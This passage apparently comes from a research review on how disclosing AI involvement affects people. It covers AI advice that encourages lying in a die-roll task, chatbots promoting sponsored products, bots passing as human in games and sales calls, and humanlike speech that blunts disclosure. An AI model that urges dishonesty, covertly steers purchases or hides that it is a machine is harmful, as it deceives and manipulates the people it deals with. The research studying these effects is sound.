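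Readers also did not know that the human advisers could earn a bonus by persuading them. The researchers suggest that people might behave differently if they knew this, but telling them would disclose a conflict of interest, not whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

### Advice as an excuse

Leib and colleagues explain their results by arguing that people lie for profit when they can justify it. A participant wants the extra money but also wants to think of herself as honest. Advice to lie gives her a justification, so she can take the money with less damage to her self-image. A program's advice can provide that justification as well as a person's can. The explanation also accounts for why honest advice failed, since people tempted to lie have no use for a reason to be honest.

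After the task, participants rated how justifiable, appropriate and common it was to over-report a die roll, on scales from 0 to 100. Among those who knew the source of their advice, people who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable (41.0 against 28.5), more appropriate (33.9 against 26.0) and more common (76.0 against 66.7) than people who had read honest advice. These differences were about the same for AI and human advice. Participants also rated who was responsible for the report, from 0 (entirely the participant) to 100 (entirely the adviser). They assigned about as much responsibility to an AI adviser (28.3 on average) as to a human one (26.9).

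Participants answered the survey after the die roll, so their answers are hard to interpret. Advice may have led people to lie by making lying seem more acceptable, or people may have lied first and then described lying as acceptable. The researchers recognise this and do not draw causal conclusions from the survey.

Some of the other answers fit the explanation less well. If people lied because they could pass the blame to an adviser, those who had read dishonest advice should have shifted more responsibility than those who had read honest advice. Leib and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups when the AI source was undisclosed (26.4 and 24.0). People who read dishonest advice also felt slightly guiltier than those who read none, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The answers therefore fit better with the idea that advice makes lying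 seem acceptable than with the idea that it gives people someone to blame.

Another possible explanation is that some participants lied because the advice pointed out how safe it was. Twelve of the 20 dishonest AI texts assured readers that nobody would see their number or find out that they had lied. This reassurance would also work regardless of its source, because anyone who had read the instructions could see that it was true. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the need for an excuse. Researchers could do so by comparing advice that only points out that the roll is private with advice that only calls lying acceptable.

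Advice can also serve as an excuse in the eyes of other people. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants could give up some of their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly. They punished less when the selfish person had received selfish advice, and more when that person had ignored advice to be generous. The amount of punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human, although participants held selfish people more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's.

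### ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem

People can also follow advice on a moral question when they have nothing to gain. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. It gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

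The researchers showed these answers to Americans, who then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto another track, where one person will die instead. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge into its path. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT, described as an AI-powered chatbot, and told others that the same text came from a "moral advisor".

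The advice changed people's judgments in both versions. The researchers concluded that its influence was almost the same whether or not people knew that a chatbot had written it, and that transparency is therefore not enough. There was no sign of a difference for the switch dilemma (p = 0.622), but the difference for the bridge dilemma was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054).

The team ran the bridge dilemma again in May 2023 with 1,269 participants, some of whom saw ChatGPT's recommendation without its argument. The table shows the percentage of people in each experiment who thought it right to push the stranger, first after advice to push and then after advice not to (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*). The gap between the two figures measures the influence of the advice.

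| Bridge experiment | "Moral advisor" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with argument | 72% and 17% (gap 55) | 63% and 25% (gap 38) |
| 2023, with argument | 75% and 18% (gap 57) | 70% and 27% (gap 43) |
| 2023, without argument | 78% and 19% (gap 59) | 77% and 23% (gap 54) |

In the second experiment, Krügel and colleagues again found no significant difference between the sources. But they tested the responses to each recommendation separately, which is less sensitive than comparing the gaps. In all three rows, the advice had less influence when people knew it came from ChatGPT, by 17, 14 and 5 percentage points. These figures fit a modest protective effect at least as well as no effect.

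Such an effect might still come from the researchers' choice of comparison. The title "moral advisor" suggests expertise and may have made the advice more influential, whereas messages without an AI label often have no named author. The 2022 results also cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could afterwards identify both their adviser and its recommendation. They therefore exclude people who missed or forgot the disclosure, whom a real disclosure policy would also have to reach.

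Removing ChatGPT's argument did not significantly change its influence. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people facing a moral dilemma take advice because it offers an easy way out of a difficult decision. Leib and colleagues give a similar explanation, but in theirs the reader wants permission to take money rather than relief from a hard choice. People who followed ChatGPT's advice gave it less moral authority than others gave the "moral advisor", but they rated the identically worded advice as more plausible. Krügel and colleagues think people may have decided first and found reasons afterwards.

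Most participants did not notice how much the advice had influenced them. In the 2022 experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. Yet the judgments they thought they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. Knowing that a chatbot wrote the advice does little to help people who believe they reached their conclusions on their own.

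These experiments used ChatGPT's answers from the month after its release. Krügel and colleagues reported in 2025 that it now recognises the trolley problem and takes neither side. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* instead reports that ChatGPT's advice on the same two dilemmas shifted from one version to the next towards sacrificing one person to save more people.

### Donations after a conversation with an AI

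A more recent experiment used a much stronger model and a live conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery with a £97 prize and asked how much of it they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before making a final decision, some people discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone. The researchers told everyone who had a conversation whether their adviser was an AI or a human.

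People who had talked to the AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that talking to the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 or raised them by about £1.

The experiment had no undisclosed group, so it cannot measure the effect of disclosure. But it casts doubt on the expectation that people trust a message less when they know an AI produced it. Participants who knew they were talking to ChatGPT rated it as much more trustworthy than others rated their human advisers (d = 0.92), and as more rational and convincing. All of them said they had talked to an AI, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to a person, even though the researchers had told them so and promised that the study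 involved no deception. As people get used to AI, they may more readily believe that they are dealing with a machine than with a person.

The AI had little influence on donations, so there was little for disclosure to reduce. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. It endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Advice that mostly agrees with people's plans is unlikely to change them. By contrast, the dishonest texts in the die-rolling experiment all encouraged the more profitable choice.

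Unlike some other experiments on generosity, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) found that people behaved more generously after human advice than after AI advice. They were also willing to pay more for human advice. Participants received the advice before games in which they could cooperate, contribute to a common fund or share money with someone else. But the human advice was more specific and appealed more to social norms, while the AI advice concentrated on risk and strategy. The results may therefore reflect the content of the advice rather than who people thought had written it.

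## Cooperation with a disclosed bot in a repeated game

Disclosure made a clear difference when the machine was a partner in the prisoner's dilemma, though it made little measurable difference to the effect of dishonest advice. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They do best together if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. The table shows the points that Anwar and Georgalos used in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), with the player's own score first.

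| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| Player defects | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, getting 37 points instead of 30 if the partner cooperates and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, each gets 17 points instead of the 30 they would get if both cooperated.

Players have a reason to cooperate in a repeated game, because a partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose the partner cooperates until the player defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. The player gains 7 points at once by defecting, but loses 13 in every later round. In the game that Anwar and Georgalos ran, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, which means an average of four more rounds. A player who defected would therefore lose an average of 52 points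 in later rounds, compared with the 7 she gained.

### True and false labels

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada to play at least 50 rounds each with one partner. About half played with another participant. The rest played with S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers chose it partly because it learns to play well within a few rounds.

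They told some participants the truth about their partner and others a falsehood, which produced four groups.

| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner was human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Partner was S++ | 160 people | 188 people |

The rows differ in how the partner played, and the columns differ in what participants believed about the partner. People cooperated in 46% of rounds when playing with S++ and 41% when playing with a human. Telling people their partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points.

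With truthful labels alone, the researchers could have compared only the 170 people who knew their partner was human with the 188 who knew it was a bot. The bot, S++, raised cooperation by playing better, but labeling it as a bot lowered cooperation. If the two effects simply add up, S++ would have looked about five points worse than a human partner, and the data would not have shown that it was the better player.

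S++ obtained the most cooperation when people thought it was human. Cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, but cooperation with S++ held steady. When people knew that S++ was a bot, it did worse than a partner they knew was human. After many rounds it caught up, but only because cooperation between humans had fallen so far.

The researchers found no sign that the gap between the two labels narrowed over the 50 rounds, even though participants had plenty of time to see how their partner behaved. The bot's programming may be part of the reason. S++ compares its earnings with a target, which starts at the payoff from mutual cooperation and falls when its partner defects. The target fell further with people who knew they were playing with a bot, and a lower target makes S++ less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The ten-point drop therefore probably reflects both people's reaction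 to the label and the bot's response to their defections.

The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. This might mean that people treated the bot fairly at first and then failed to repay its cooperation. But the margin of error for the first round is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in the third.

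Almost everyone noticed the label. After the game, the researchers asked participants what they had read about their partner. Only ten answered incorrectly, and the researchers excluded them and their partners from the results. Most people would remember an icon in a social media feed less reliably.

The ten-point drop also comes from comparing people who were told the truth with people who were falsely told the bot was human. When a company says nothing about its bot, some customers are unsure whether they are dealing with a person, so disclosure would probably change their behaviour less.

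### A loss for the players

Disclosure reduced the machine's influence in this experiment, which is what many supporters of disclosure want. But S++ was influencing people to cooperate, which benefits both players. Participants who cooperated more also earned more, with a correlation of 0.58 when they played with bots and 0.52 with humans (1 would be a perfect correlation).

That correlation doesn't show how much money the label cost anyone, because a participant with a cooperative partner would tend to cooperate more and earn more with or without a label. Still, the label probably lowered the earnings of the people who received it, since both players earn less when both defect than when both cooperate. By contrast, when a company loses sales by disclosing its bot, its customers may be no worse off.

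Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call this a tradeoff between transparency and efficiency, where "efficiency" means how much cooperation a partner obtains. They discuss two practical cases but tested neither. In the first, a help desk customer might get an answer sooner from a bot but prefer to wait for a human out of prejudice. *Human-Machine Interactions*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development press release on the study, suggests that such a help desk could work faster if it passed as human. In the second, disclosure might help, since people may find it easier to criticise a product when they know they won't hurt anyone's feelings.

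If a bot were designed to exploit its partner, people who cooperated less after disclosure would be better off. The experiment used only a bot that rewarded cooperation, so it cannot show whether disclosure would make people warier of a harmful bot than of a helpful one.

The researchers also tried to keep the bot's benefit while disclosing that it was a bot. They told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot, but added that people seemed to do better when they treated it like a human. These participants cooperated about as much as those told only that it was a bot. However, one added sentence is a weak intervention, and participants could not check the claim before they played.

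### Agreeing in advance not to know

If disclosure makes people worse off and advice doesn't help, some might prefer not to be told they are dealing with a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that such people would have to agree to this as a general policy, before they dealt with any particular bot.

The researchers see a weakness in their own comparison with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. The screen made hiring fairer as well as more efficient, but they argue that nobody needs to be fairer to a machine, and that concealing its nature may sacrifice respect and dignity for efficiency. The comparison also fails because jurors at a blind audition know what the screen hides, while someone who mistakes a bot for a human does not know that anyone is hiding anything from her.

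It is also unclear who would have to agree, since a law or a majority vote would bind people who had refused. No one could check whether a particular bot was following the policy. People might accept hidden bots because some of them behave like S++, but fraudulent callers would then benefit from the same nondisclosure. A list of approved uses wouldn't help someone on the phone who had no reason to suspect she was talking to a machine.

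In Nature Middle East (2019), the data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt raised another objection. He hoped people would have a default "right to know" in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that contact with another person has benefits that are hard to quantify, and that developers who mainly want efficiency can easily overlook them. Counting cooperative moves would not measure these benefits either.

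EU law now largely settles the matter, because Article 50 of the AI Act has no exception for people who have agreed in advance not to be told.

*The Dilemma of AI Transparency*, a column in Speech Technology, favours disclosure for a different reason, that people will eventually get over their prejudice. If so, disclosure would reduce cooperation only temporarily. Fifty rounds with S++ did not remove the effect, but years of using chatbots might.

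### Why people cooperate less with machines

People cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the "machine penalty". *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes it as a recurrent finding. Outside economic games, drivers are also less likely to give way at a junction to a self-driving car than to a human driver.

The penalty does not seem to come mainly from distrust. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies in which human and machine partners performed equally well. People behaved less generously and less morally towards the machines, but generally trusted them about as much as humans and did about as well at the tasks. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI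 to be as cooperative as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

Yasseri and colleagues infer that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling obliged to return its cooperation. Disclosure may weaken only the sense of obligation. If that happened in the 2019 experiment, the label made people less considerate but no more careful, so the result provides little evidence about whether disclosure puts people on guard against manipulation.

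People may feel less obliged to a machine because nobody seems to lose when they take advantage of it. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested this with 1,198 people. Participants reciprocated substantially more when they knew a human would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew nobody would. A booking agent that says it is an AI and names the customer it is calling for might therefore lose less cooperation than one that says only that it is an AI. The European Commission's guidelines ask for both disclosures.

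### Language models as partners

Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, so most of their evidence predates agents built on large language models. The closest later test of the label itself is *When Trust Collides* (2025). Every partner was a language model, but participants read that it was a human, a rule-based program or a language model. They still cooperated about six percentage points more with the supposed human than with either kind of AI. Cooperation was almost the same whether they thought their partner was a rule-based program or a language model.

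A model that can talk may make up for this loss. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,152 people, mostly university students in China. Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before every choice. Their partners were either other participants or GPT-4 agents given one of three instructions. "Selfish" agents pursued their own score, "cooperative" agents tried to help their partner, and "fair" agents balanced both players' interests, with a slight preference for their own.

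In half of the groups, the researchers stated from the start whether the partners were humans or "intelligent machines". People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans. They cooperated much less with the selfish agents, but they also cooperated less with the cooperative ones (d = −0.52), taking advantage of agents that almost always cooperated and kept their promises.

There was no significant difference between fair agents and human partners (d = 0.11). The margin of error is roughly 0.23 either way, so a gap of a third of a standard deviation would also fit the data. Some of the penalty remained in any case. Participants agreed to cooperate with fair agents more often than with humans, but they also broke more of those agreements.

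Wang and colleagues compared machines with humans, and participants knew which they were dealing with. Because the study did not use false labels, as the 2019 experiment did, it could not separate the effect of the agents' behavior from the effect of disclosure. The label may have put the fair agents at a disadvantage, which they made up for by being better at reaching agreements. If so, their success is compatible with the six-point loss in *When Trust Collides*.

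The other half of the groups learned only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". The main results were the same, so even the cooperative agents did not match human partners when people were unsure which they were dealing with. People who consented in advance to a policy of concealment would be in a similar position, because they would know that any partner might be a bot. The gain that S++ made by passing as human may depend on people not suspecting that it is a bot.

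Anwar and Georgalos found no drop in cooperation with a disclosed AI once people could talk to it. In 2026 they had 234 participants at two British universities play seven games, each with several rounds against the same partner. Most played with GPT-5.2 and knew it. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner | Opportunity to chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
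| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Human | Before every round | 76% |

One conversation before each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points. With chat before every round, cooperation was eight points higher with the AI than with a human, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference shrank to three points in the last three games.

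Other differences between the groups complicate this comparison. People playing with the AI had 120 seconds to chat, while human pairs had 40, and the two groups played at different universities. There was also no group of human pairs who could not chat, so we cannot tell from the 49% figure whether people cooperated less with a silent AI than they would have with a silent human. People did exploit the silent AI. GPT-5.2 cooperated at the start of almost every game without chat, and when cooperation later broke down, the human defected first 99.6% of the time.

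Both GPT-5.2 and the cooperative GPT-4 agents could talk, but only GPT-5.2 did as well as a human. The most likely reason is that exploiting it had consequences. GPT-5.2 usually defected after a participant defected, and participants played the next round with the same partner. The cooperative GPT-4 agents hardly ever defected, and participants moved on to a new partner each time. Yasseri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they took to be machines.

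Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which rules people followed when they could chat before every round. With a human partner, the most common rule was to copy the partner's last move, which fitted about 40% of participants. With the AI, that rule fitted nobody, and the most common one was to cooperate whatever the partner did (40%, compared with 15% with a human). The two rules lead to the same choices until someone defects, and fewer than one round in six with the AI came after a defection, so these estimates are uncertain. If the estimates are right, people who knew they were playing with an AI were less ready to retaliate against it than against a person.

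## Disclosure in sales calls, freight dispatch and crowdfunding

Unlike players in a laboratory game, customers can end the interaction. A financial company in Asia lost most of its bot's sales when the bot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a bot.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 of the company's customers to six groups to receive a scripted sales call offering to renew a loan. Inexperienced staff called one group, proficient staff called another, and a voice bot called the other four. One of these four groups never learned that the caller was a bot. The bot told the second group at the start of the call, the third after the conversation, and the fourth after the customer had decided.

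When the bot did not disclose that it was an AI, it sold as well as the proficient staff and about four times as well as the inexperienced staff. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by 79.7%. This is a relative fall, which could mean a drop in the purchase rate from 20% to 4% or from 5% to 1%. It left the bot selling slightly less than the inexperienced staff.

Customers who knew they were talking to a bot found it less knowledgeable and empathetic. But the bot followed a script, and when the researchers analysed the undisclosed calls, they found it about as knowledgeable and empathetic as human staff. They conclude that customers were reacting to the idea of talking to a machine rather than to how well it performed.

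The loss was smaller among customers who had used AI before. The researchers could not assign that experience at random, so these customers may have differed in other ways, such as being more comfortable with technology. But if the experience itself made the difference, the loss would probably be smaller today, because far more people now use AI. People in 2019 also had good reason to expect little from a telephone bot. The 79.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about current bots, though it is good evidence about the scripted bots of that time.

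### Fewer replies but as many acceptances

Disclosure reduced replies to a Chinese freight platform's voice bot, but the platform apparently lost no business. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to receive calls from different versions of the bot. The bot names a route and asks whether the driver can take a load, and someone else discusses the price later.

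In the disclosed version, the bot opened by calling itself the company's "AI customer service" (literally "intelligent customer service" in Chinese). It then introduced itself again as the company's dispatcher, exactly as the undisclosed version did. Some versions also used interjections such as "well" and "super", or filler words such as "um" and "uh", much as Google Duplex had.

The table shows approximate rates for a typical driver, calculated from the regression results in Xu and colleagues' online appendix. Drivers who did not respond count as unwilling.

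| Bot's manner of speaking | Disclosed as AI | Drivers who responded | Drivers willing to take the load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 85% | 35% |
| Plain | Yes | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections | No | 91% | 46% |
| Filler words | No | 92% | 55% |
| Both | No | 92% | 49% |
| Both | Yes | 87% | 50% |

With the plain bot, disclosure lowered the response rate by 11 percentage points. Drivers could hear the disclosure only after picking up, so the drop presumably came from people who answered and then gave up on the call. But the share of drivers willing to take the load did not fall. The confidence interval for that effect runs from about −2.4 to 4.0 percentage points, so disclosure is unlikely to have reduced the number of acceptances by more than about 7%.

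Most of the drivers who dropped out would probably have turned the load down anyway. Among those who responded, willingness was 7.5 points higher with disclosure than without it. This is probably because the disclosure drove away drivers who were not interested, since hearing that the caller was an AI seems unlikely to make a driver keener on a load.

These drivers refused to engage with the bot, which is different from resisting its influence. Resisting would mean hearing the offer and giving it less weight because a bot made it, whereas people who refuse to engage end the call before they know what the offer is. The argument that disclosure protects people holds only if they resist, or at least if the calls they abandon are the harmful ones.

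The loan customers may have done both. *Machines vs. Humans* reports that the fall in purchases holds up after allowing for unanswered calls and hang-ups. If disclosure had only driven away uninterested customers, those who stayed on the line should have bought more often, as the drivers did. But disclosed calls were much shorter, and Luo describes the customers as curt, so some who stayed on the line may still have cut the bot off before it had explained the offer.

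The two decisions also differed. Truck drivers need loads, and a driver who said yes had not yet agreed to a price. The loan customers had to make a financial commitment in response to an offer they had not asked for.

### Disclosing late, or in a humanlike voice

A company that has to disclose that it uses a bot may still be able to choose when to do so and how the bot sounds. In these experiments, both choices helped the company keep its influence.

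Luo and colleagues found that later disclosure reduced the loss of sales. Customers who learned they had dealt with a bot only after deciding provide little evidence about this, because the disclosure could not change their decision. Those who learned it after the conversation but before deciding are more informative. They could still have turned the offer down because it came from a bot, but they bought more often than customers who had known from the start. They may have minded talking to a bot more than buying from one, or they may have already made up their minds by the end of the conversation.

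Companies that use AI to call people in the EU must tell them so by the start of the conversation. If the law didn't specify when, a company could make its whole sales pitch before disclosing the AI.

Even when the law dictates when a bot must disclose that it is an AI, a platform can still make it sound humanlike. When the bot disclosed but used interjections and filler words, 50% of drivers were willing to take the load, compared with 35% for the plain bot that disclosed nothing. Its response rate was also at least as good, so the platform could disclose and still do better than before by changing how its bot spoke.

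That comparison combines two changes, however. Among humanlike bots alone, disclosure lowered responses by 5.5 points, half the loss for the plain bot, and had no significant effect on willingness. The loss was smaller partly because it is measured in percentage points and few drivers ignored the humanlike bot to begin with. Disclosure cut the odds of a response (the number of drivers who responded for each one who did not) by about half for both bots. The humanlike voice seems to have raised responses enough to make up for the drivers' reaction to disclosure, without weakening that reaction.

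Xu and colleagues think the humanlike features worked by increasing trust, because drivers were more likely to share information with bots that had these features. About half of drivers shared information with the plain, undisclosed bot. The figure was 7.5 percentage points higher for the humanlike bot, even though it had disclosed that it was an AI.

Alternatively, "um" and "uh" may have led some drivers to doubt or forget the disclosure they had just heard, especially as the bot went on to call itself the dispatcher. If so, the platform disclosed that the caller was a bot but left some drivers unsure of it. A regulator who wanted to prevent this would need rules on how a bot sounds as well as on what it says.

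The platform has since adopted the humanlike features. Among 572 drivers the bot called both before and after the change, willingness to take a load rose by 12 points. This comparison had no control group, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

### Kickstarter's disclosure rule

On 29 August 2023 the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI in a project. Their answers appear in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. This tells backers how creators used AI to make a product or its publicity, not that they are talking to a machine, but it raises the same question of whether people act differently when they know AI is involved.

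Kickstarter applied the rule to everyone at once, so nobody could compare randomly chosen projects with and without it. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, instead used difference-in-differences, comparing how funding changed for AI-related projects with how it changed for all the others. They collected 35,832 projects that ended between August 2022 and August 2024, and classed about 15% of them as AI-related because their titles or descriptions contained words such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT".

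Suppose that after the rule, funding fell by 10% for a typical project without AI and by 46% for a typical AI-related project. Without the rule, the AI-related project would have been expected to keep 90% of its earlier funding, but it kept only 54%. Since 54 is 60% of 90, the estimated effect of the rule would be a 40% loss. This assumes that both kinds of project would otherwise have followed the same trend. Wang and Liang found no significant difference between the two trends in the year before the rule.

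AI-related projects raised an estimated 39.8% less money and attracted an estimated 23.9% fewer backers because of the rule. Their chance of reaching the funding goal fell by 5.7 percentage points.

Matching trends before the rule do not guarantee that they would have continued to match without it. Generative AI spread quickly in these two years. If it brought many hastily made projects to Kickstarter, or if backers grew tired of AI for other reasons, AI-related projects would have lost funding even without a disclosure rule.

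Another difficulty is that Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related only if its title or description used an AI term, so backers could often have learned about the AI before the rule existed. For these projects, the rule added detail to that information and made it more prominent. A 40% loss is surprisingly large for such a change, unless backers had been overlooking the earlier mentions. Most of these projects may not have carried a disclosure at all, since only about 1,200 projects in the whole sample did.

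Wang and Liang also ran a narrower analysis of 4,880 projects, in which they matched those that disclosed AI use with similar projects from before the rule. The estimated loss was larger, at 63% of funds and 47% of backers. The main estimate may be smaller because it includes projects without a disclosure. But the earlier projects may have used less AI, or none, so the larger figure could also include the effect of backers recognising AI-made work for themselves and disliking it.

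The wording of the disclosure also mattered. In four online experiments with 318 people in total, Wang and Liang showed participants one of two versions of a real disclosure and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how willing they would be to back the project.

| Feature of the disclosure | Willingness when high | Willingness when low |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of AI involvement | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Clear detail about how the creator used AI | 4.8 | 3.2 |
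| Personal, sincere tone | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Very enthusiastic tone | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Each version had only about 40 readers, and the averages leave out 52 people who misjudged which version they had read, but funding on Kickstarter itself followed the same pattern. Participants seemed to be judging the creator. They rated the creator's competence at 2.6 out of 7 when AI had done most of the work, compared with 5.8 when AI had played a small part.

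Creators can therefore recover some of the loss through wording, as the freight platform did through voice. A clear account of how they used AI also helps backers judge the project, whereas an "um" gives a truck driver no information.

Disclosure can also weaken written appeals, where people can't respond by hanging up. Niu, Wang and colleagues report a fundraising experiment in *AI helps until you say it does*. Letters written by people and letters written by AI increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when the researchers disclosed that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a person's letter. By contrast, *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* describes a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment in which people responded better to advertisements that disclosed ChatGPT's involvement.

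### Customers who start the conversation

The sales bot and the freight bot phoned people who had not asked for a call, but someone who contacts a company with a problem has more reason to keep talking. Van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal (2024), in *Understanding users’ responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots*, gave 194 people a made-up problem with a food order and had them discuss it with a chatbot called Sara. For half of them, Sara's introduction included the words "a chatbot".

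These words had no significant effect on how humanlike Sara seemed or on how much participants felt they were in someone's company. They also did not significantly increase awareness that Sara was not human, so the disclosure may have added little to what participants had already worked out. With about 97 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of d = 0.4 but could easily have missed one of 0.2. Because it measured perceptions of the chatbot, not purchases, it does not contradict the result from the loan calls.

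In interviews with eight other people, the researchers found that a friendly tone and a willingness to help mattered more than whether Sara was artificial. They also review experiments by Mozafari and colleagues in which disclosure reduced trust when the service was critical to the customer but not when it was less important. When the chatbot failed to solve the problem, disclosure increased trust, perhaps because people expect less of a bot and forgive it more easily.

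A recent trial suggests that sales agents that disclose they are AI can now do about as well as human staff with customers who choose to talk to them. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, tested Javo, an agent his own company sells. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant to visitors on 100 websites. On the 20 sites that also had human sales staff, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo made a purchase or took a similar step, such as booking, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person.

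These percentages exclude visitors who saw the greeting and ignored it, so they don't count people who refused to engage. Across all visitors offered Javo, including those who never used it, revenue per visitor was 10% higher than with no agent. So disclosure did not stop the agent from selling. But every version of Javo disclosed that it was an AI, so the trial cannot show whether it would have sold more without the disclosure.

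### Protection or a lost offer

The experiment counted only purchases, not whether customers needed the loan, so it can't show whether those who refused were better off. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher, Luo argued that bots benefit consumers because companies that save on labour can charge less. On that view, customers who hung up were turning down a better deal, but only if the company passed its savings on.

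If the loan was a bad deal, disclosure gave customers little lasting protection. It made the bot less persuasive but gave them no information about the loan. Proficient staff sold the loan as successfully as the undisclosed bot did, so the company could have restored its sales by having them make the calls. The main obstacle would have been the cost of those staff, which might at least have led the company to make fewer calls.

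The drivers lost little either way. Disclosure did not measurably reduce the number willing to take a load, and the platform usually offers each load to about ten drivers, so if one hung up, another could take the load.

Kickstarter's backers had the best reason to change their decisions, because the disclosure described what they were paying for. If heavy use of AI means a worse product or a less capable creator, the disclosure rule helped backers avoid bad projects. If not, it cost good projects money. Wang and Liang measured how much projects raised, not whether they delivered what they had promised, so their results don't show which happened.

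In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose a book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot instructed to promote them. Warning people about the promotion and labelling the sponsored books reduced the chatbot figure to 55.5%, but the difference was not significant. The margin of error allows for a reduction of about 12 points, which would still leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

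## AI labels on political messages and news

People reading a political message have no call to end and usually nothing to buy, so an AI label can protect them only by changing how they judge the message. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans, which is the one behind the Stanford HAI policy brief. An AI label made no significant difference to how much a message persuaded people.

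In June 2024 the researchers had GPT-4o write four messages of about 100 words each. One argued that colleges should pay their athletes salaries, and another that social media platforms should be liable for users' harmful posts. The other two argued against geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) and against importing drugs. The team chose topics on which few people had firm views, because a label can only weaken a message that would otherwise persuade people. They asked the model for two pieces of evidence from expert sources and a quotation from an expert, and then corrected its factual errors.

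Each participant rated their agreement with one proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated their agreement again. According to the 2025 preprint by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, one group read that the message came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", another that it came from a policy expert, and a third only that it was "information". Participants also picked a number from 1 to 10, supposedly to select their model, expert or message, but their choice did not affect the text.

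| Label | Rise in agreement | Perceived accuracy (0–100) | Willingness to share (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.44 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.73 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.35 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

Agreement rose by 9.74 points on average, and none of the differences between labels was statistically significant. The comparison between the AI label and no label matters most for the law, because human-written text would carry no label. After adjusting for topic and starting views, agreement rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than without one (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label changed perceived accuracy by −0.35 points (−2.67 to 1.96) and willingness to share by −1.65 points (−5.49 to 2.19).

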